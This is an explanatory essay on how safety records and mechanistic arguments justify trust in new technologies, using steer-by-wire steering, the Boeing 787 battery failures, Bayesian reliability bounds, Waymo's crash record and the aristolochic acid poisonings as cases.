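# Safety Records and Mechanistic Arguments as Grounds for Trusting New Technologies

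## What kinds of evidence can show that a new technology is safe?

People trust technologies on two main grounds. The first is a safety record, meaning that many people have used the technology for a long time and few have been harmed. The second is an understanding of how the technology works that gives reasons why it should not cause harm. Aircraft certification and drug approval rely on both grounds, in different proportions. Current arguments about artificial intelligence also rely on both, although AI products change every few months and nobody fully understands their inner workings. The two grounds often agree, but safety is harder to judge when only one is available or when they conflict.

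Mercedes-Benz, for example, offers its electric EQS with a choice of two steering systems. In the ordinary electromechanical system, a motor helps the driver and a physical connection runs from the steering wheel to the road wheels, as in nearly all cars. The optional system, steer-by-wire, has no such connection. According to the product-testing magazine Consumer Reports, it relies on software with redundant sets of motors and sensors. To support the safety of steer-by-wire, the company has tested it for more than a million kilometres on test benches, test tracks and public roads. It also explains why a fault should not leave the driver helpless. The system has two signal paths, and if the steering failed completely, the car could still turn by steering its rear wheels and braking individual wheels.

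The old and new steering systems perform the same function on different substrates. A substrate is the material or machinery that carries out a function, here metal shafts and joints in the old system and software, sensors and wires in the new one. The old system has a long safety record, meaning the observed history of a technology's use, including which harms people did and did not see. Exposure is the amount of use behind a record, measured in miles for cars, flight hours for aircraft, patients for drugs and tasks for software. A failure rate is the chance of a specified harmful failure per unit of exposure.

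Some of conventional steering's safety record is public. *Passenger Vehicles in Fatal Crashes by Vehicle-Related Factors, 2018-2020*, from FMCSA, the US agency that oversees trucks and buses, lists steering as a factor for 24 passenger vehicles in 2018, 19 in 2019 and 26 in 2020. It lists tyres for more than 400 in each of those years. Calculating a failure rate would require dividing such counts by the distance all cars travelled, and the counts can include only faults that somebody noticed after a crash. Even so, the record covers far more driving than that of steer-by-wire. At 15,000 kilometres a year each, fewer than seventy private cars cover a million kilometres in a year.

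Steer-by-wire doesn't have a long safety record, so the case for it relies on a mechanistic argument, which judges whether something is safe or dangerous from how it is built and works rather than how often it has failed. The argument is that steer-by-wire has two signal paths, so if one fails, the other still works. This is a reasonable argument that engineers use widely, but it holds only if no single fault, such as a mistake in software that both paths share, can disable both at once. Mercedes-Benz makes the argument in a few sentences and gives no failure rates.

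### From past cases to future cases

A driver who chooses the old steering because it has worked for decades is using past cases to predict future ones. The driver assumes that the conditions that matter, such as parts, roads and upkeep, will stay similar.

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies our assumption that the future will be like the past. Bread has nourished us before, so we expect the next loaf to nourish us. Logic alone cannot prove that it will, because a loaf that fails to nourish involves no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because every argument from experience already makes that assumption. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* surveys philosophers' replies, and one of the more modest is that we need only show that the next loaf will probably nourish us. Engineers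 rely on past experience without waiting for philosophers to settle the question, but one of Hume's remarks still applies to their work. He wrote that experience gives us certain knowledge of "those precise objects only, and that precise period of time". Anyone who extends that experience to later years, or to things that merely look similar, has to justify doing so.

Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) gives the best-known example of a good record that failed to predict harm. A man feeds a chicken every day, and the chicken comes to expect food when it sees him. One day he wrings its neck. The chicken's record contained no errors, and more days of feeding would not have improved it. The chicken lacked effective exposure, which is the part of the exposure in which a given harm, if present, would have appeared and the observer would have noticed it. Until the man had a reason to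 kill the bird, no day in the record tested whether he would. Russell commented that the chicken needed a more refined idea of what stays uniform in nature. Here that would have meant some understanding of why people keep chickens, which is a simple mechanistic argument.

### From structure to behaviour

The other inference uses a description of how a thing is made to predict how it will behave. It depends on the description being correct and complete.

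Mechanistic arguments do not escape Hume's problem of induction. In the chapter *On Induction*, Russell imagines someone who, when asked why the sun will rise tomorrow, appeals to the laws of motion. The only reason to trust those laws is that they have held so far. But there is much more evidence for them than for the sunrise alone, since each sunrise is just one of countless cases of the laws. A good mechanistic argument gives an engineer the same advantage, because even a new bracket relies on steel and bending mechanics that have a very long record. The advantage lasts as long as nothing left out of the argument interferes.

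In 2004, Boeing decided to use large lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner, for a job that airliners had left to older types such as nickel-cadmium. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noted in 2006 that lithium-ion cells were "significantly more susceptible" to internal failures leading to thermal runaway, a rise in temperature and pressure that feeds itself. According to accident investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing identified one known fault, overcharging, that could make a cell vent with smoke and fire, and designed protections to make overcharging extremely improbable. For short circuits inside a cell, Boeing relied partly on a test from November 2006, in which the battery's Japanese manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through one cell of a charged battery. That cell smoked and its neighbours grew warmer, but none of them vented.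 Boeing concluded that a short circuit would stay within one cell.

On 7 January 2013 the battery that starts the auxiliary engine failed in a Boeing 787 parked in Boston. One cell had short-circuited internally, and thermal runaway spread to other cells. Nine days later the main battery of another 787 failed in flight over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. The NTSB found that overcharging had not caused the Boston failure.

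The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to the FAA, pointed to the set-up of the nail test. GS Yuasa had tested a battery without the electrical and mechanical connections it has in an aircraft, and well below its maximum operating temperature. When the NTSB repeated the test at 70°C, again without the ground connection, thermal runaway spread to every cell. When it repeated the test with a ground wire at about 11 to 14°C, the runaway stayed in one cell, but a large current melted the wire and arcing welded the cell to the battery case. Neither version reproduced all the damage from the Boston incident. Boeing had a fair account of how a battery behaved on a bench, but not of how it behaved in an aeroplane.

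### Evidence for a mechanism and evidence from one

The phrase "mechanistic evidence" is ambiguous, and this causes much confused argument about safety. *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* (Aronson, La Caze and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes evidence *for* a mechanism from evidence *from* a mechanism. Evidence *for* a mechanism supports the claim that it exists or works in a certain way, while evidence *from* a mechanism uses an established mechanism to support a further conclusion. A mechanism here is, roughly, a set of parts and activities organised so that they regularly produce some effect, or a pathway along which an influence travels.

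Their discussion of drug side effects shows both uses. Some drugs disturb the heart's rhythm, and the warning sign is that one interval on the electrocardiogram gets longer. Researchers traced this change to drugs that block a particular potassium channel in heart muscle, and their findings are evidence for a mechanism. Drug companies now routinely test new compounds on that channel, for instance in sheep heart fibres, and drop the ones that block it. They are using evidence from the mechanism to reject drugs before any patient is harmed.

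A conclusion drawn from a mechanism can be wrong even when the mechanism is real. The drug dalcetrapib raises HDL cholesterol, and people with more HDL tend to have less heart disease. Investigators gave dalcetrapib or a placebo to 15,871 patients at high risk. HDL rose as expected, but patients on the drug had just as many heart attacks and other cardiovascular events, and the investigators stopped the trial. They had good evidence that the drug raised HDL, but they inferred too much from it about heart disease. Boeing made a similar mistake when it drew a conclusion about flight from the nail test, which was evidence only of what a short circuit does in a battery on a bench.

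According to *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* (Auker‐Howlett and Wilde, 2019), the philosopher Miriam Solomon holds that accounts of mechanism are nearly always incomplete but seem complete, and that in medicine they serve to suggest treatments, not to show that the treatments work. Auker‐Howlett and Wilde reply that this counts only against mechanistic reasoning used alone. Knowledge of a mechanism is a poor guide to the net effect, because an unknown mechanism may mask or overwhelm the known one. A comparison of outcomes measures the net effect but can leave its cause in doubt. They compare combining the two kinds of evidence to reinforcing concrete with steel, where the concrete resists compression and the steel resists tension.

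A safety record reflects the combined results of every mechanism at work, including those nobody has described, but only under the conditions the technology has met. An explanation of how the technology works gives some grounds for judging which other conditions are similar enough for the record to apply. But the explanation needs evidence of its own. Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanisms*, insist that a description of a mechanism without evidence is a just-so story. If such a story is persuasive, it raises confidence in the technology's safety without supporting it.

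### Combining the two: Bayes' rule

Anyone who has both a record and an explanation needs a way to put them into one judgement. Bayes' rule is the standard one. It starts from a prior, the probability that an assessor gives to a claim before some new evidence comes in, and yields a posterior, the probability after taking that evidence into account. The rule is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

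Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator reviews 100 new designs, each with a convincing mechanistic argument, and that 10 have a dangerous flaw the argument missed. The prior probability that a design is flawed is then 10 per cent. All the designs go through a trial that exposes half of the flawed ones and passes every sound one, so 90 sound designs and five flawed ones pass. For a design that passes, the posterior probability of a flaw is 5 in 95, or about 5 per cent. The odds that it is sound rise from 9:1 to 18:1, because a sound design was twice as likely to pass as a flawed one.

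If the trial could not have exposed the flaw, as in the chicken's case, all 100 designs pass and the probability stays at 10 per cent, however long the trial lasts.

In this calculation, the mechanistic explanation sets the prior and the safety record updates it. This is the usual arrangement, but others are possible. *E-Synthesis*, a Bayesian framework for judging whether a drug causes a harm, treats each proposed mechanism as a separate variable and attaches laboratory findings to the individual links in that mechanism. New mechanistic evidence can therefore change the judgement, as new cases can.

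A failure usually changes a judgement of safety much more than a success does. Boeing had estimated that a cell in the 787's battery would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. When the second battery failed, the fleet of 50 aircraft had flown 51,662 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such failures in that time would have been below one in ten thousand. An assessor who had been 99 per cent sure of the estimate, and had given the remaining 1 per cent to a rate of one in 25,000 hours, should have been less than 1 per cent sure of the estimate after the second failure. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three cases of overheating cells in fewer than 250,000 flight hours, which is still more than a hundred times the estimated rate.

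### Why new technologies are the hard case

A new technology's safety record is shortest when the decision to use it matters most. Someone has to certify the aircraft, license the drug or buy the car before any record of its use exists. The first users then create that record, and everyone later benefits from it.

When a new technology has no service history, assessors often rely on transfer, the use of one system's safety record as evidence about a different system or setting. GS Yuasa had none for the Boeing 787's battery cell, so it used the record of about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed. Boeing based its figure of one venting in 10 million hours on that record. GS Yuasa's analysis did not compare how the two kinds of cell worked or the conditions they worked in. The figure also depended on a calculation of how much a record without failures can prove.

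Evidence from use arrives when it is hardest to act on. The NTSB explained in its letter that aircraft manufacturers have to settle their designs early because certification takes years, and that changes become harder still once the aircraft is in service, since they can require extensive recertification. Mechanistic evidence can arrive sooner if someone looks for it. As early as 2000, researchers on US Department of Energy programmes had found that an internal short circuit could cause thermal runaway in a lithium-ion cell, and that the runaway might spread to neighbouring cells. The NTSB thought that if the FAA had consulted such experts, it might have seen the need for a certification test for this. It recommended panels of independent experts early in any programme that introduces new technology.

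Boeing's redesign of the 787 battery, which the FAA approved in April 2013, aimed to make cell failures rarer, but safety no longer depended on their being rare. Engineers put more insulation between the cells, enclosed the battery in stainless steel and added a duct to carry fumes out of the aircraft. In January 2014 a cell in one of the new batteries overheated and vented on a 787 parked at Tokyo's Narita airport. According to the preliminary findings, the enclosure contained what the cell released.

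## How much does a long record without failure prove?

None of the roughly 14,000 cells behind Boeing's battery estimate had failed. Dividing failures by hours would give a failure rate of zero, but a record without failures doesn't show that the rate is zero. It does put an upper limit on the rate, and a longer record gives a lower limit.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a technology has the same probability p of failing in each hour, regardless of what happened in earlier hours. Its chance of surviving n hours is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn), where e is about 2.718.

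A high failure rate would make a long clean record surprising. By convention, statisticians count a result as surprising if it had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives pn = 2.996, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n units of exposure without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95 per cent. After 1,000 hours the bound is 3 in 1,000, or one failure every 333 hours, so a machine that has run for six weeks without a fault may still break down every two weeks on average. One failure in the record raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

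The rule also gives the length of record that a claim needs. Supporting Boeing's rate of one venting in 10 million hours at 95 per cent confidence requires 30 million failure-free hours. Fourteen thousand cells in continuous use would accumulate that in about three months, so Boeing's figure was arithmetically plausible, but applying the record to a different cell was the weak step.

The n in the formula has to be effective exposure, not total exposure.

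The word "confidence" also has a narrow meaning here, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It means that if the true rate were worse than the bound, a record this clean would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of occurring. The probability that the technology is that safe also depends on the prior, so it need not be 95 per cent.

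### Even odds of doubling the record

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out a Bayesian version. They imagined an observer with no prior belief about a program's failure rate, who therefore gives every possible rate the same weight. The program then runs for t0 hours without failing. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each rate λ by e^(−λt0), the chance that a program with that rate would have survived the test. High rates lose nearly all their weight and low ones keep most of it. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over the weights that remain gives

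chance of t more hours without failure = t0/(t0 + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of 10 more is 99 per cent and the chance of 100 more is 91 per cent. The chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, as it is for doubling a record of any length, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9 per cent.

An observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate also arrives at the 3/n bound. After a test of length t0 without failures, the probability that the rate exceeds b is e^(−bt0), which falls to 5 per cent when b is 3/t0. Littlewood and Strigini admitted that nobody is so ignorant, but argued that representing ignorance differently would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude between the reliability required and the reliability that testing could show.

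According to *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013), civil aviation regulators want no catastrophic failure in the entire life of all aeroplanes of one type, and usually express this as a probability of about one in a billion per flight-hour. An observer with no prior belief must already have seen a billion hours without failure to have even odds that the next billion will also be free of failure. A single computer would need 114,000 years to run that long. For 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in a billion per hour, the record must be three times as long.

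Even a whole service life without a catastrophic failure would not show that a fleet met the target. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, flying for 30 years and just meeting the target, has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure. That implies about 100 million flight-hours. If the fleet retired without a catastrophe, the 3/n bound would be 3 in 100 million per flight-hour, 30 times the target rate.

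Littlewood and Strigini examined how much prior belief an assessor would need to make up the difference. They took a more modest requirement, an even chance of surviving a million hours, and supposed that the program had run for 1,000 hours without failure. To conclude that it met the requirement, the assessor had to start by giving the program a 46 per cent chance of lasting a million hours in one example and a 49.9 per cent chance in another. In these examples the test raised the assessor's confidence by a few percentage points at most, so nearly all of the final confidence came from the prior belief.

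### Repairs and good methods

Most programs fail during testing, and fixing them makes them more reliable, but with sharply diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the mean was 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long. The faults that cause failures most often show up early, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures and each repair helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

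A repair can also introduce a new fault. To be sure it hasn't, an engineer has to rebuild much of the clean record by running the repaired program for a long time without failure.

Developers often appeal instead to their methods, which have always produced reliable software before. Littlewood and Strigini treat each project as a trial in which the method succeeds with some unknown probability. If an assessor starts by giving every value of that probability equal weight and then sees n successes in n projects, the expected chance of success in the next project is

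(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After five successes, the estimated chance that the next system will meet its target is 6/7, or 86 per cent. After ten it is 92 per cent, which leaves one chance in twelve of a miss. Reaching 99 per cent takes 98 successes in a row, and few organisations have built that many flight-control systems.

Littlewood and Strigini thought even these figures were optimistic. The rule assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, but software engineers have no agreed way to measure how similar two projects are. For example, they ask whether building an automatic landing system is like building a fly-by-wire system, and leave the question open. The rule also assumes that the earlier systems were ultra-reliable, which nobody had shown.

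### What changed in twenty years

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid. Computers had become so cheap that engineers could simulate very long periods of operation, which removed much of the difficulty with n. But a billion simulated hours are weak evidence if the simulator feeds the program unrealistic inputs, or if the software that checks the program's output fails to catch wrong answers.

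Reliability requirements had become stricter. The computerised protection system of the British nuclear plant Sizewell B had to have a probability of failure of no more than 10^-7 each time it was called on, and the limit for a newer British reactor design was 10^-9. Nobody was yet collecting data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" of a program later turned out to be false, though such data might have justified strong priors.

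Littlewood and Strigini also clarified that they had not proposed a fixed limit, such as 10^-4, on how reliable software can be shown to be, although their work is commonly read that way. How much anyone can claim depends on the system and on the evidence that people can feasibly collect.

They said that if they were rewriting the paper, they would put more weight on confidence, particularly on the probability that a program contains no dangerous faults. Careful development is evidence about that probability, but much weaker evidence that a program fails, say, less than once in 100,000 uses.

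Strigini and Povyakalo later calculated how much such a belief increases the confidence that a clean record justifies. Suppose an assessor is 50 per cent sure that the safety software in a car model has no dangerous faults, and the fleet then runs for a year without a failure. The assessor can then be more than 80 per cent sure that a fleet of the same size will run for another year without one. If the assessor was 90 per cent sure at the start, the figure is above 95 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who has no prior belief, would be 50 per cent sure after the same record.

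Strigini and Povyakalo obtained these worst-case figures without asking the assessor how bad the software might be if it has faults. The method, conservative Bayesian inference, derives the least favourable conclusion consistent with the few beliefs that an assessor can defend.

### How far must a self-driving car drive?

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how far a self-driving car would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe. The study used the method behind the 3/n bound, which gives 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or 275 million miles.

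A car could easily fail this test and still be safer than human drivers. If its true fatality rate were half the human rate, its chance of covering 275 million miles without a fatality would be 22 per cent. If it were a tenth of the human rate, the chance would be about 74 per cent.

RAND's method does not use prior knowledge of the car's design. Zhao and colleagues included such knowledge by applying conservative Bayesian inference to the same question. In their example, a manufacturer aims for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and an assessor is 90 per cent sure before any road testing that the car meets this goal. This confidence might come from simple safety subsystems that back up the machine-learning driving software and that engineers can verify by conventional means. The assessor then needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95 per cent confident that the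 car is as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is initially only 10 per cent sure that the car meets the design goal needs 476 million.

An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the car meets its goal has not said how the other 10 per cent is divided among worse failure rates. The car might be slightly worse than its goal or far worse, and infinitely many complete priors fit the stated belief. Zhao and colleagues proved that, of these priors, the one that gives the lowest confidence after a fatality-free record puts all its weight on two failure rates.

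The first rate, with 90 per cent of the weight, is the design goal, the highest rate that the assessor's belief allows. The second, with the remaining 10 per cent, is just above the human rate. Doubt is hardest to remove there, because a car barely worse than a human driver takes the longest to tell apart from a good one. A few million miles without a death would remove doubt about a car that kills someone every million miles, and doubt about a car slightly better than human drivers wouldn't count against the claim.

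With only two possible rates, the calculation needs just the odds form of Bayes' rule. Confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19:1, so an assessor who starts at 9:1 needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Driving n miles without a fatality multiplies the odds by e^((p − ε)n), where p is the human rate and ε the design goal. This factor reaches 2.1 at 69 million miles. The table applies the same formula to four starting beliefs.

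| Confidence in the design goal before driving | Starting odds | Factor needed to reach 19:1 | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1:9 | 171 | 476 million |
| 50% | 1:1 | 19 | 273 million |
| 90% | 9:1 | 2.1 | 69 million |
| 95% | 19:1 | 1 | none |

An assessor who gives the design even odds needs almost exactly the mileage RAND calculated, while one who is already 95 per cent sure needs no driving at all. Each extra percentage point of prior confidence replaces millions of miles, so the argument that justifies that confidence in the design needs at least as much scrutiny as the mileage.

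The method's caution also limits it. No number of miles without failure can support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the assessor never stated a belief about anything better. The worst-case prior also depends on which measure of safety is being assessed. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who uses the worst case for one measure to calculate another will err towards optimism.

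A single death raises the mileage needed to show that the car matches human drivers. The classical method then needs about 435 million miles instead of 275 million. For the assessor who was 90 per cent sure, the formula of Zhao and colleagues gives about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. The second figure rises so much because the least favourable prior now puts the 90 per cent on a car so safe that a death would have been almost impossible, which makes the death strong evidence that the car is not that safe.

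All these figures assume that the car does not change. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to new versions and new cities, where the assessor has to state how likely the car is to be at least as safe as before.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has by far the longest published record of driverless operation, with 271.3 million miles in five US urban areas through June 2026. It compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same places, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

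| Outcome | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% lower |

The first two rows are based on hundreds of expected crashes, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Early studies also found fewer crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo researchers at 7.1 million miles, which found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes, and a later one at 56.7 million miles, which found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

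Waymo's record has only recently become long enough to draw conclusions about serious injuries. Over 7.1 million miles, human drivers at today's benchmark rate would have had one or two such crashes, so a company whose cars were no safer could have had none by luck. By June 2026, human drivers would have had about 58 over the distance Waymo had driven, and Waymo had three. If Waymo's true crash rate would produce eight or more on average over that distance, the chance of three or fewer would be less than 5%.

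Waymo's figures for individual cities show why a record without serious crashes has to be judged against the distance driven. The company had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so its table lists a 100 per cent reduction for each. Human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance in Los Angeles, 3.6 in Austin and 1.9 in Atlanta, where Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles. A fleet with the human crash rate would have had roughly a 1 in 20,000 chance of no serious crashes in Los Angeles, about 3 per cent in Austin and about 15 per cent in Atlanta.

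The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has checked part of the record independently. Waymo has to report minor contacts that a human driver would not report to the police, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles from all companies, 22 per cent met that standard, including doubtful cases. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

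IIHS could study only Waymo's rate, because other operators do not publish their mileage.

Some critics object to comparing Waymo's cars with the average driver. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that Waymo's expensive new cars are being compared with old cars and distracted drivers, so the figures may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. Insurance data over 25 million miles partly answer this objection, since Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. That comparison accounts for the age of the cars but not for the drivers, and nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone.

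Another complication is that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), and an empty car has no occupants to injure. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

The record is least conclusive about deaths, although it covers almost exactly the 275 million miles that RAND's method requires. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August 2026. In two, human drivers struck empty Waymos from behind. The third happened in Dallas that month, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), when a human driver hit a pedestrian,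 who was thrown into a Waymo. Nobody held Waymo responsible for any of them.

The Dallas death falls outside the 271.3 million miles, which leaves at most two within them. Human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have had three. With two deaths, the 95 per cent upper bound on Waymo's rate is about twice the human rate. Leaving out both deaths because Waymo was not to blame would lower the bound to almost exactly the human rate. But a fair comparison would also have to remove such deaths from the human figure, which would lower the target rate and raise the mileage needed. Waymo says it has too few miles to report on deaths separately. With one fatality, the assessor who was 90 per cent sure would need 1.6 billion miles, which would take about eight years at Waymo's recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter.

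The cars would change in that time, as they already have. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) finds that Waymo's reported crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026 involved three software versions. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because each has too few to be judged separately. The published rates are therefore averages over several versions, and the newest has the shortest record.

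The comparisons also exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven comparatively little. In November 2026 one of its cars drove into a freeway construction zone, and the next day another tried to overtake police officers who were holding back traffic. According to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Waymo's driverless freeway service, citing similar incidents since May.

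## What harms can a long record miss?

Waymo's crash figures come from surface streets, and more miles there would not have shown how its cars respond to police officers holding back traffic on a freeway. Every safety record has a similar limit. An absence of observed harm is evidence of safety only for the exposure in which that harm could have happened and been noticed, which can be a small part of the total.

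### Counting the uses that could have shown the harm

Suppose a medicine seriously harms one user in 1,000. If researchers watch 3,000 users for as long as the harm takes to develop, the chance that none of them comes to harm is 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent, so a clean result would be good evidence that the true risk is lower than 1 in 1,000. But suppose the harm takes ten years to develop and the researchers followed only 300 of the users for that long. The chance of a clean result is then 0.999^300, or about 74 per cent. A medicine this dangerous would probably pass, and its maker could truthfully say that 3,000 people had taken it with no known harm.

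Poor detection has the same effect as short follow-up. If researchers follow all 3,000 users but recognise only one harm in ten, the chance of recording none is again about 74 per cent. For rare harms, one formula covers both cases:

effective exposure = total exposure × share of uses in which the harm could have appeared × chance of noticing it if it did

The last column of the table puts the result into the 3/n bound.

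| Share of 3,000 uses that would have shown the harm | Effective exposure | Chance of a clean record if one use in 1,000 is harmful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 22% | 1 in 500 |
| 10% | 300 | 74% | 1 in 100 |
| 1% | 30 | 97% | 1 in 10 |

A safety record has a different effective exposure for each harm. A two-week trial is a good test for allergic reactions but a very poor one for cancer, and years of safe handling could not have shown that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone. The clean record alone is also not enough to work out the two shares in the formula, because estimating how long a harm would take to develop, or what it would look like, requires some account of how it might happen.

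### A remedy with 2,500 years of use

*Aristolochia* plants contain aristolochic acid, which scars the kidneys and causes cancer of the urinary tract. People have taken them as medicine for 2,500 years, according to *Aristolochia Herbs and Iatrogenic Disease* (Tomlinson, Fernandes and Grollman, 2020). A Chinese text of about 200 BC recommends them for coughs and asthma, and Roman physicians used them in gynaecology, according to *Synthesis and Cytotoxicity Evaluation of Denitroaristolochic Acids* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). In eighteenth-century Britain, people with gout took them in a mixture called Portland's Powders. Stony Brook Medicine's *Aristolochic Acid Research* gives an estimate that 100 million people in China alone have taken such remedies.

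Doctors in Brussels discovered the kidney damage when two young women who had followed the same slimming regimen developed rapid kidney failure of the same unusual kind. The doctors then surveyed the city's kidney units and found seven more women under 50, admitted in 1991 and 1992, who had all attended the same slimming clinic (Vanherweghem, Tielemans and colleagues, 1993, *Rapidly progressive interstitial renal fibrosis in young women*). By January 1994, Vanherweghem (1994) had counted 71 cases, and 35 of the patients were on dialysis or living with a transplant. The Belgian total eventually reached about 100. The clinic's pills were supposed to contain the herb *Stephania tetrandra*, but a manufacturing error had replaced it with *Aristolochia fangchi*.

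Cancers followed, and when one transplant patient developed a tumour, the hospital offered to remove the failed kidneys and ureters of 43 others with end-stage disease. Nortier, Muniz Martinez and colleagues (2000) report in *Urothelial Carcinoma Associated with the Use of a Chinese Herb (Aristolochia Fangchi)* that 39 accepted and 18 of them, or 46 per cent, already had cancer. Nineteen of the other 21 had abnormal cells. The risk rose with the dose, with cancer in 8 of the 24 patients who had taken up to 200 grams of the herb and 10 of the 15 who had taken more.

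The patients had taken the pills for 13 months on average, and their kidneys reached end-stage failure between 3 and 85 months after they stopped. Anyone counting end-stage failures only during treatment would have found none among these patients. Even in this outbreak, which began with a sudden exposure at a single clinic, most of the harm appeared after the period when people would naturally look for side effects.

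Exposure in Taiwan was far wider. Taiwan's health insurance covers herbal medicine, and its records for 1997 to 2003 show that doctors prescribed remedies containing, or likely to contain, aristolochic acid to about a third of a random sample of 200,000 people. Taiwan also has the world's highest reported rate of cancer of the upper urinary tract. Chen, Dickman and colleagues (2012), in *Aristolochic acid-associated urothelial cancer in Taiwan*, looked for two traces of the acid in tissue from 151 patients with these cancers. The first was a chemical residue bound to kidney DNA, which lasts for years and proves exposure. They found it in 60 per cent of the patients they could test. The second was a rare kind of mutation in a gene that suppresses tumours. It made up 53 per cent of the mutations they found in that gene, compared with 1.4 per cent in cancers of the same organs worldwide.

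The residue alone would have proved little, because 60 per cent of a comparison group with a different kidney cancer also had it. None of that group had the mutation, however, which links the acid specifically to the urinary cancers. About a quarter of the urinary cancer patients had both the residue and the mutation. Investigators who understood the mechanism could therefore recognise cases long after the exposure, when patients' memories and doctors' notes would have been little help.

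Chen and colleagues assumed that cancer appears 20 to 40 years after exposure, an estimate drawn from poisoned villages in the Balkans. Taiwan banned most herbs containing aristolochic acid in 2003, and Jhuang, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Latency period of aristolochic acid-induced upper urinary tract urothelial carcinoma*, followed more than 750,000 people to see when the extra risk began to decline. Among the middle-aged, the decline mostly began seven to nine years after the ban. Among people over 60, they saw no decline by 2016. Yang, Chen and Wang (2014), in *Chinese Herbs Containing Aristolochic Acid Associated with Renal Failure and Urothelial Carcinoma*, had predicted that if the acid was to blame, the risk would fall about a decade after exposure stopped. The prediction held at least for the middle-aged, which strengthens the case for causation.

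### Why traditional use did not reveal the harm

Traditional practitioners learned from what they could see, and a cough that improved within a week was easier to see than kidneys that failed years later. *Traditional Herbal Medicine in Mesoamerica*, a survey of remedies in a region where people take *Aristolochia* mostly for digestive trouble, attributes the public's difficulty in connecting the plant with kidney disease to this delay. Many patients who took the herbs also never fell ill, possibly because people differ in the enzymes that activate the poison or break it down, as *Contribution of biotransformation enzymes to the development of renal injury* (Stiborová, Hudeček et al., 2010) suggests.

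The small number of cases, as well as the delay, made the harm hard to notice. Among the people Jhuang and colleagues followed, about 13 in 10,000 of those with little or no recorded exposure developed the cancer between 2005 and 2016, compared with about 28 in 10,000 of the most heavily exposed. A practitioner with 1,000 heavily exposed patients would have seen about three cancers in twelve years, when one would have been normal. No single practitioner could have told that difference from chance, even with perfect records and patients who never moved away. Patients with kidney failure would in any case have gone to a hospital, where the staff might never have asked about herbs.

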